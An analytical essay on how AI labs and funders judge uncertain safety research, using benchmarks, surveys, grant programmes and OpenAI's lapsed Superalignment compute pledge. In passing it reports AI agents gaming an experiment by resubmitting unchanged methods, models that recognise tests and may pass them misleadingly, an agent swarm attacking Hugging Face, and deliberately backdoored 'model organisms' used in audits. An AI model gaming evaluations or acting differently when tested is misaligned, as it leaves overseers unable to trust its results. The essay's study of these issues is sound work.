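# How AI labs should fund and evaluate safety research when returns are uncertain

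## What makes the returns on safety research uncertain

Safety research at AI labs is work meant to reduce the harm that large AI models may cause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their competitors all do some of it. It uses the same money, staff and computing power as capability research, which is work meant to make models more able, whatever its effect on risk. A lab has to choose its safety projects, and decide how much to spend on them, before anyone knows which will succeed. It also doesn't know how much safer a success would make people, which is much harder to find out.

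Safety research and capabilities research overlap. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent harm and also make the model more useful. A gain in ability from safety research is called a capability spillover. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that outsiders can detect and count a lab's compute but have a harder time telling which part of it is used for safety work.

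### What the work is and what it consumes

Alignment means trying to make a model's behaviour, goals and values match what its developers intend. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) trained a small language model to stop stating things it "privately knows to be false" when under pressure. They then used benchmarks (standard sets of scored test problems) to check whether it did this less often.

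Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model, whereas behavioural tests show what a model does without explaining how (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to an MRI scan for AI models. On a smaller scale, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a method that searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that tracks the right answer, without being given any right answers to learn from.

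Monitoring means watching a model while it works and stepping in when something goes wrong. Chen and colleagues needed it for their own experiment because AI agents did most of the research. They monitored 1,601 records of the agents' work and threw out the 2.4 percent that showed cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

Tests for dangerous abilities measure what harm a model could help someone do. In an "uplift study", one group uses the model to attempt a task, such as one relevant to making a biological weapon, and another group attempts the same task without it. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists such studies among the priorities for biological and chemical security.

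Some of this work is cheap. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, spent roughly $4 an hour to run an AI agent, and gave each training method about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. Larger experiments compete for the chips that serve customers and train the next model. In Gan's hypothetical scenario, a lab gives 5 percent of its compute to safety research, 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers. Some projects also need access to unreleased models. Chen and colleagues tried their procedure on an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A university group could not have done this without Anthropic's cooperation.

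### Technical success, transfer and risk reduction

The value of a safety project depends on whether it achieves its technical aim, whether the method still works on stronger models, and, if it does, how much it reduces the chance of harm. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows why these three questions should be kept separate, though people tend to conflate them.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concerns weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. If the weak teacher scores $W$, the strong student scores $S$ after this training, and the same student would score $C$ had it learned from correct answers, then the measure of success is

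$$\frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

A result of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did not hurt the student's performance. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues say in their fuller account of the experiment that they had expected failure in many of the directions where the agents succeeded.

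The project reached its aim, but its methods transferred less consistently to other tasks. The best method, which the agents had developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify this method as one that had scored 0.78, not the one that had scored 0.97, although Anthropic's news post says that the "most effective" method went into the trial. They also suspect that they drew out the model's preferences badly. The trial tested one idea in one way, so it is thin evidence about safety methods in general, but it is reason enough for a lab not to take transfer for granted.

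Chen and colleagues got better results, with methods that kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had worked on. The starting models had only about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so even the larger models were much smaller than a lab's flagship model. The team's trial on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint is more impressive. Only about 2,400 training examples brought the model close to the released version's alignment scores, though the study measured just ten failures. More capable models can also be harder to test, whatever their size. Casper and colleagues report that some recent models show signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that they can recognize that they are being tested. A safety method could then pass on a stronger model because the model recognized the test, even if the method did not work.

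Experiments can answer both of these questions if labs pay for them. They are much less useful for estimating safety productivity, which is how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) states that nobody has measured it in units of hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Gan's model needs a number, so he fits one to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With that number, a lab that put all its compute into safety would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. If the true productivity is half as great, each halving takes 5.8 months, and there are no data to show which figure is nearer the truth. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly states that it is often uncertain how well measures already in use prevent harm.

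O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of research separately for tractability and importance. Tractability was whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Importance was whether solving the problem and applying the solution would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The importance scores are the closest thing in the survey to an estimate of risk reduction, but they record what specialists believe, since there was no risk reduction to observe.

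The three uncertainties multiply. Let $p$ be the chance that a project reaches its technical aim, $q$ the chance that the method then works on the models that matter, and $d$ how much the probability of harm falls if it does. The expected reduction in risk is $p \times q \times d$, provided that a failed project leaves the risk unchanged. Good experiments can reduce the uncertainty about $p$ and $q$. But if $d$ might be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percentage points, the estimate of the project's value is still uncertain by a factor of fifty.

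### Why a clean record proves little

For the worst harms, $d$ is hard to estimate by counting harms before and after the research, because there are almost none to count. These harms are tail losses, which are very large but have a small probability. If a lab has never had one, it cannot tell from this whether the reason is its safety research or luck.

Red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave, can also leave it unclear whether a safety method works. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out this difficulty mathematically. Suppose, for illustration, that a model produces some harmful output in one of every 10,000 trials on average, a safety method halves that rate, and the lab runs 520 trials to check. The original model will produce no harmful outputs in those trials about 95 percent of the time, and the improved model about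 97 percent of the time. A clean result is only 1.03 times as likely if the method works as if it does nothing. The lab would need about 60,000 clean trials in a row for that ratio to reach twenty to one. Exactly one harmful output in the 520 trials would be nearly twice as likely if the method does nothing as if it works.

One in 10,000 is also a high rate for a catastrophe, and the calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) attributes the problem to a difference in aims between mainstream AI work, which improves average performance, and alignment, which has to limit the worst case. A system with excellent average performance can still make a few extreme errors. Aviation engineers, who have faced this problem for longer, aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but they treat the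 figure as a target for the safety argument and do not claim to have measured it.

Smaller incidents provide some information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a warning. But he has to extrapolate from an event that did minimal economic damage to one that might do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

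Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the lab's public list of safety goals, gives a more everyday example. Anthropic ran an oversight process on a sample of its training data to check that the data fitted the principles it wants its Claude models to follow. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the lab stopped running it routinely, and a later re-run also flagged nothing. The data may have been clean, or the check may have been unable to detect what was wrong with them, and the two cases look identical from the outside. In the second case, anyone reassured by the check had false assurance, which is belief that a model is safe, based on a safety method or test that does not work. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog think it unlikely that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they will know if they have.

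### How this differs from product research

Product research can fail too, but a lab that improves its product collects most of the reward, while much of the benefit of safety research goes to people who never pay the lab. Casper and colleagues point out that misuse and malfunctions that start in one place can do harm anywhere in the world, so a method that prevents them also protects strangers and competitors' customers. The lab bears the whole cost, including the compute it could have sold. A lab that considers only its own revenue will therefore spend less on safety research than is best for society, even if it knows exactly what the research would achieve. Some safety work does help sales, because Casper and colleagues also find that worries about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). They argue that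 rival labs can share certain safety findings without losing much competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety.

The returns on safety research also depend on when it is finished. A late product loses some sales, but a safety method that arrives six months after the model that needed it may have missed the harm it was meant to prevent, and nobody knows the deadline in advance. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a series of such deadlines, because the safety work for each stage of development has to be ready before the next stage begins. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of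 capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for alignment. He also warns that commercial incentives push labs into a race, which shortens the time available.

Another source of uncertainty is that the lab paying for a safety test is usually the lab that wants to sell the model. Casper and colleagues note that risk assessments determine whether developers can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Sometimes the lab must meet a go-ahead condition, a safety result it has to show before it trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. The lab may also have to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic, for example, publishes Risk Reports on how far its own models pose catastrophic risks.

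This conflict of interest can do damage even when everyone is honest. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), traditional safety cases start from a full list of hazards, but no such list is possible for AI systems because some dangers appear only in testing that resembles real use. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop looking for hazards. When a clean test is weak evidence, that decision can easily lean towards release. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to a lab, like the access supervisors sometimes have to banks, and he has committed Anthropic to doing this.

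### Ways of paying for uncertain work

A lab can manage its spending on such research in several ways, and often combines them. It can set a fixed target, which is a result, score, date or share of spending that it chooses in advance and later judges met or missed. It can use staged funding, paying for a project in instalments and releasing each one only after someone has reviewed the results of the last. Staged funding is valuable because it gives the lab the option to stop, which is the right, but not the duty, to end a project after an early result. The lab can also hold a milestone review, a scheduled meeting where experts judge whether the researchers have learned enough to continue, change or stop the project.

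Venture investors have long funded young companies in stages, starting with a modest sum and adding more only if the early signs are good. They lose their stake if a company fails, but a success may return it many times over, so a portfolio made up mostly of failures can still do well. Staged funding in a lab borrows the assumption of a bounded downside, meaning that a funder can lose no more than the money, staff time and compute it put in. On that assumption, Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment put at risk about $18,000 and some of its researchers' time, and the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 added only its own cost.

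## How safety research is assessed today

Funders judge a safety project at least twice, first as a proposal and again when it has results. Both times, they are paying for a lower chance of harm, which they cannot observe, so they rely on indicators such as the team's record, a benchmark score or a lab's decision to use the method. Each indicator gives some evidence about whether the project reaches its technical aim ($p$), whether the method works on the models that matter ($q$) or how much risk it then removes ($d$), but seldom about all three.

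### How outside programmes choose

Labs pay for some outside research through shared funds. One of these, the Alignment Project, belongs to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total then reached £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

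Roughly one applicant in eight passed the first stage, and three in five of those received funding. Most of the selection happened at the first stage, based on a short form. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applicants 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, another 500 for deliverables and dates, and 200 to justify the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant earlier works. The published timetable left one week between the closing date and the shortlist.

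AISI assessed the forms for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Feasibility and the team's ability to deliver bear on $p$. An actionable project has tangible outputs and a way for developers or regulators to use them. $q$ requires this, but the criterion doesn't test $q$. Relevance comes closest to $d$, but an applicant can meet it by picking an important problem without estimating how much of that problem a success would solve. None of the five criteria covers capability spillover. The innovation criterion may make it harder to learn about $q$, because AISI wanted projects that go beyond incremental improvements, and an applicant who proposed to rerun last year's method on this year's strongest model would have had trouble arguing that theirs did.

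Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor" from AISI. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment. The rules also let every funder score applications by its own criteria, so a lab could favour work that suits it. OpenAI says its money has no influence on which projects win, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News.

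AISI normally pays Alignment Project grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. AISI's *Grants* describes a similar payment system for its smaller Challenge Fund. At the end of an Alignment Project grant, grantees write a final report, which the project team checks against the outcomes agreed at the start. This checks $p$, but rather narrowly, since a grantee can deliver everything in the agreement without reducing the risk. The projects are also short. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months in general, and 4 to 6 months for those that AISI funds directly, so many will finish before the models they are meant to make safe exist. AISI had announced a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer, but *The Alignment Project*, the programme's home page, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

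The AI Safety Fund is smaller and discloses less. It dates from October 2023 and has received a little over $10 million from philanthropists and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so an association of labs now manages the grants. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, that share more than $5 million. It cites "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or give the criteria. Judging by their titles, at least seven of the 11 projects build or run tests of models. SecureBio, for instance, is testing whether AI agents can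 carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

### Asking specialists to rank the field

Tests of models also did well in the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to tell funders which areas of research to prefer. They divided technical safety and security research into 105 areas and invited 515 people, mainly authors of papers they had picked as examples of each area. Fifty-three replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose categories that matched their own expertise and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. The survey's ranking score, called promise, multiplies the two averages:

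$$\text{promise} = \bar{I} \times \bar{T}$$

where $\bar{I}$ is average importance and $\bar{T}$ average tractability, so the maximum is 25.

Research on forecasting which abilities appear as models grow came first with a score of 21.25, its average importance rating (5.00) multiplied by its average tractability rating (4.25). But only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. One more importance rating of a neutral 3 would have lowered that average to 4.5 and the score to 19.1, moving the area from first place to joint fourth. The number of raters varies a lot among the top areas. Sixteen people rated work on finding hidden abilities in models, which came sixth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with too few ratings and describe their results as directional. They also say that an area needed an average of at least 4 on both scales to make their list of the 15 most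 promising, but two areas on the list have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50.

The broad pattern in the survey is more reliable than the exact ranking. Six of the top ten research areas aim to improve tests for dangerous abilities. Respondents also agreed most about evaluation and monitoring, and disagreed most about work that puts safety mechanisms into practice. Part of this pattern may come from respondents favoring their own fields, which O'Brien and colleagues could not check because the replies were anonymous. One respondent feared a spillover in which the top-ranked forecasting research would also help to build more dangerous abilities.

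A large lab should be careful with the tractability scores because they assume a budget of $10 million over two years. Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, but a lab that can spend several times that sum, for longer, might reasonably rank this work much higher. The importance scores measure how strongly people agree that the benefit would be significant, so two areas can both score 5 even if one would remove ten times as much risk as the other. Using an importance score as a multiplier therefore doesn't make it an estimate of $d$.

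### Peer review and citations

Other researchers are often the first to judge a project once it has results. Peer reviewers read the paper and decide whether the methods support the claims. They can catch a missing comparison or a badly chosen statistical test, so their approval is some evidence about $p$. But they seldom rerun the experiments, and a referee for a university group's paper has no unreleased model to try the method on.

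Peer review also misses many weaknesses. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes an audit by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks from top peer-reviewed conferences. The auditors still recommended eight design improvements to make benchmarks measure what their creators say they measure.

Citations record how much attention a paper gets, but that attention can go to the wrong part of the paper. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from research on whether image-recognition systems still work when the pictures are corrupted. Early papers proposed safety scores that adjusted for a model's general ability. Later papers drifted towards scores that rise with general ability, so ordinary progress looked like progress in robustness. Someone counting citations would have seen a thriving line of safety research throughout. Neither citations nor review provide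 much information about $q$, and at most they show what people who like the paper think about $d$.

### Benchmark scores and general ability

Ren and colleagues focused mainly on benchmarks, which look relatively objective. They worried that a lab could train a bigger model, see its scores rise on tests described as safety benchmarks, and present this as safety progress. They call this safetywashing. To find out how many benchmarks allow it, they measured whether models' safety scores correlate with their general capabilities.

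They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. They put these in a table $B$, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then found the single direction, $PC_1$, along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. A model's capability score is its position along that direction:

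$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Finally, for each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between models' capability scores and their safety scores. This compares only the order of the models, so 100 percent means identical rankings and −100 percent means reversed rankings. They treated anything under 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. The results for some of the safety benchmarks are below, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer.

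| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, for experiments in supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
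| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to trick a model into helping with harm | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that helps with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general ability. The negative numbers matter as much as the positive ones, because on those tests the more capable models were less safe. Ren and colleagues also show that people's guesses about which benchmarks are independent of ability are often wrong, and that a small change of formula can decide it. When they tested calibration, meaning whether a model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident, one common measure followed accuracy almost perfectly (95.5 percent). This measure,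 the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(a_C - C)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a_C(1-a_C)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

where $C$ is the model's stated confidence and $a_C$ is the share of its answers at that confidence that are right. The second part shrinks as a model gets more answers right, even if it is no better at judging its own confidence. The root-mean-square calibration error comes from the first part alone, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1 percent.

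One objection is that if more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, people benefit whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues would reply that this improvement will happen without safety funding, so funders should spend the money on problems that the next increase in scale won't solve. This is right about the effect of additional funding as long as truthfulness scores keep rising with general capability in future models, but such correlations can change. Two of the tests, one for language and one for images, may once have measured something distinct from general performance, but by 2024 their results were nearly indistinguishable from it.

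The figures are also imprecise. Even if the 26 models had been independent, a measured correlation of 80 percent could reflect a true value anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent, and one of 40 percent could reflect anything from about zero to 70 percent. The models were not independent, since several came from the same developers. The paper's conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research goes well beyond what such correlations can show. The models are old, with Llama 3 70B among the strongest.

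Later work mostly supports this warning and adds another. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight that were uninformative or unreliable. They found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly linked to capability tests than to one another, though the link was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The result held for models from both before and after October 2024. Their finding on bias is less encouraging than that of Ren and colleagues, who found most of the bias tests they tried fairly independent of capability.

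On the bias test BBQ, a model might read about a man and a woman who both go to the gym and have to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable." A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ turned out to correlate more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is also often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

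Desai and colleagues warn that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Correlations among tests of refusal were often near zero or negative, as were those among tests of bias and among tests of the ability to detect unsafe content. They point out that this may only mean that "bias" covers several different things, but a lab can still improve on one bias test and not on another. A test's format also predicted agreement better than its subject did, and the strongest influence was whether another AI model did the marking. A project that raises scores on three refusal benchmarks may therefore have found which answers AI models mark highly.

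*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement in tests of AI agents. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last on R-Judge at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. AgentHarm's main score ignores whether a model refused, so an agent too weak to finish a harmful task looks as safe as one that declines to start. For a funder this is a problem with $q$, because a stronger model with the same inclinations would finish the task.

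Wang and colleagues found that how closely safety scores followed general ability depended on which measure they took from the same test. On R-Judge, models that did better on a general-knowledge exam were also better at telling safe behaviour from unsafe (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly any better at recognising the safe cases (0.16). The study is exploratory, with one run per model, and it shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, safety on AgentHarm seemed to trade off against recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

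A funder's simplest protection is to compare the same model before and after the safety method is applied, and to publish its capability scores with the results. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last, because researchers ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular. A funder can enforce the comparison more easily than the research community can, by making it a condition of the grant. Benchmark scores would then be decent evidence about $p$, but still weak evidence about $d$. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, found that few weight failures by severity, so preventing ten embarrassing mistakes can count for more than preventing one disaster. Thirty-four of the 40 also run in a sandbox, an artificial environment that limits the harm an agent can do and may differ from the settings where people use the agent.

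### Adoption in production models

A lab that builds a method into a model it sells has tried the method on a current system with its own training process and accepted the tradeoffs. This is better evidence about $q$ than any academic benchmark, because a method that does well in experiments can still help little in a production model. In Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, for example, a promising method gained only half a point.

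But labs adopt methods for several reasons at once. A technique is easy to adopt if it also makes a model more helpful or takes almost no resources. Instructions in a model's prompt telling it to behave safely take about as few resources as any safety measure, and the *Taxonomy* review reports that across several benchmarks they reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 percent. A method that prevents a rare catastrophe but makes the model slower, or makes it refuse more ordinary requests, may go unused even though its $d$ is larger. Funders who count adoptions will tend to favour the research that needs their money least, because it pays for itself.

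A safety test's popularity is a poor guide to whether it measures something distinct from general ability. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on one part of the bias test BBQ as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison with the questions about bias. Scores on that part had a 76.8 percent correlation with general ability.

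### Flaws planted on purpose

A clean result on any of the measures so far may come from a check that doesn't work. Researchers can partly settle this by having one team train a model to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal or a habit of writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, gets a fixed amount of time to find it with the tools being tested. The first team then checks the answer. Some specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey recommended this kind of work, both exercises with opposing teams and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait to study it.

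A benchmark can be gamed in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested a hypothetical judge that answers "unsafe" to every case in R-Judge. It scored 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, $F_1$, ahead of five real models that could tell safe behaviour from unsafe. $F_1$ gives no direct credit for recognising safe cases, so if a share $\pi$ of the cases are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. On R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527.

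To see what a planted-flaw test is worth, suppose that a team finds the flaw in a share $h$ of the flawed models and reports a flaw that isn't there in a share $a$ of clean ones. If the chance that a new model has such a flaw was $f$ to begin with, then after an audit that finds nothing it is

$$\frac{f(1-h)}{f(1-h) + (1-f)(1-a)}$$

In an invented example, a model has a 20 percent chance of having a flaw ($f$), and the audit team detects 80 percent of flaws ($h$) and wrongly reports a flaw in 10 percent of clean models ($a$). An audit that reports no flaw then cuts the chance of a flaw to about 5 percent. The formula also shows why the exercise needs some clean models. A team that always reports a flaw would find every planted one, and without clean models nobody would notice that its reports are worthless.

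The weak point is $h$, because a flaw that researchers train into a model in a week may be cruder than one that develops over months of training, and auditors who know a flaw is there will keep looking until they find it. If the true detection rate for natural flaws is 30 percent, the same clean audit leaves the chance of a flaw at about 16 percent, only slightly lower than before the audit. A respondent in O'Brien and colleagues' survey similarly worried that researchers may be able to detect abilities they already suspect but will find unexpected ones much harder to detect. Planted flaws therefore give unusually good evidence about $p$ for detection methods, but the test doesn't measure the step from planted to natural flaws, which is part of $q$. Finding a flaw also doesn't reduce risk until somebody fixes it or holds the model back.

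### Company scorecards and internal decisions

Several groups publish grades for AI companies' safety, but these are not grades for their safety research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed assessments, grades 12 companies' policies for identifying and handling catastrophic risks. It scores each policy on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

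A funder can't use these scores to choose projects, because they don't assess individual projects. Stelling and colleagues deliberately left out research papers and reports on individual models, partly because large companies publish more of them. If a lab's interpretability team made a breakthrough, the lab's score would stay the same until someone rewrote the framework. The scorers also checked only whether the framework describes a process, not how good the process is. Companies' rankings also depend on what is graded. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

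The scores also reflect company policies only as they stood at the time of the study. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that had scored 34 percent. SaferAI, which conducted the study, discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

A framework does affect the value of research in one way, by committing the lab to act on the results. A test that reveals a dangerous ability reduces risk only if the lab responds, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for big steps like pausing development. A funder could treat a firm commitment as a reason to expect a larger $d$ from the same research. For loss of control, where research is most clearly needed, the frameworks typically describe open research directions instead of actual safeguards.

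None of the scorecard's four headings (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk) covers how a lab chooses among those directions. Labs do disclose some of their reasoning. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic lists goals and explains why it stopped one check on its training data, and the reports on its weak-to-strong experiment give the cost and include the disappointing trial. But these documents describe work that the lab chose to do and then write up. Outsiders can at least see that the Alignment Project selected 60 of more than 800 proposals, and on what criteria, whereas a write-up of a single project doesn't show how many alternatives the lab rejected or why.

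## Fixed targets: deadlines, compute pledges and prizes

A lab can make its safety research easier to judge by announcing a target before the work starts. Input targets set what the lab will commit, such as a share of its compute. Output targets set what the research has to achieve, such as a benchmark score or a working tool, and deadlines set the date. Most real targets combine these, and the best-known one in AI safety, which OpenAI announced in 2023, had all three.

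### The case for a target

Safety teams compete for chips with teams whose work brings in revenue. In any quarter, an executive can make a reasonable case that the safety work should wait three months. If that happens four times in a row, the lab has lost a year of research without anyone deciding to cancel it. Setting aside a share of compute for safety in advance guards against this, because the lab chooses the share before anyone knows which product will run short of chips.

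Targets also let employees, journalists and regulators compare a promised number with what happened, even if they have no opinion on the quality of the research. When a deadline arrives, the lab has to say whether it met, missed or changed the target. Without a deadline, a project that is making no progress can continue for years on the grounds that research is slow.

A lab that commits to a fixed share may choose the wrong one. But in Gan's model, where a regulator sets how a lab divides its compute, a regulator who commits to constant shares before learning how well safety research works does almost as well as one who chooses constant shares after learning this. The finding does not hold when safety work also advances capability, because the size of the spillover then changes which shares the regulator can accept. Gan tested only some possible safety technologies, and his numbers come from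 judgements about risk, but the result weakens the argument that a lab should wait for better information before committing.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI therefore promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

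The phrase "secured to date" limits the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, possibly including chips it had ordered but not received. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of everything the company would have in that time, so the amount would grow with the company. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be only 1.25 percent of its compute four years later.

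About six people familiar with the team's work told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it never got the promised compute on any of these readings (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, 2024). The team's allocation was far below 20 percent. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between OpenAI's quarterly budget reviews, but senior staff routinely turned the team down. In December 2023 the team published experiments on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, the problem that Anthropic's AI agents later worked on. One source said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

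Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. All the sources were anonymous, OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and he does not say how much compute the team received. Leike's public statement that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" supports the sources' general claim of a shortage.

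Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, less than eleven months after the announcement. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that OpenAI's safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and they put more weight on testing models in development. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI described the change as folding the researchers into its wider research arm. One argument for this is that researchers who work beside the model builders may find it easier to get their methods used. But the change also left no separate team whose compute anyone could count.

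### Wording and enforcement

Part of the failure came from the vagueness of the target. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, a team with very little compute in May 2024 was still on schedule. The reporting therefore shows that the team had too little compute, but doesn't quite prove that OpenAI had broken its word by then. That schedule would also be a poor one. Gan's model favours early spending on safety because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk.

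OpenAI also pledged the compute to a problem and expected "many teams" to contribute, which would have let it count work done elsewhere in the company. Constantin (2026) later reported that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. A lab with a similarly loose pledge, such as "20 percent for safety", could try to count this overhead, even though it is an operating expense and most of it does not fund research.

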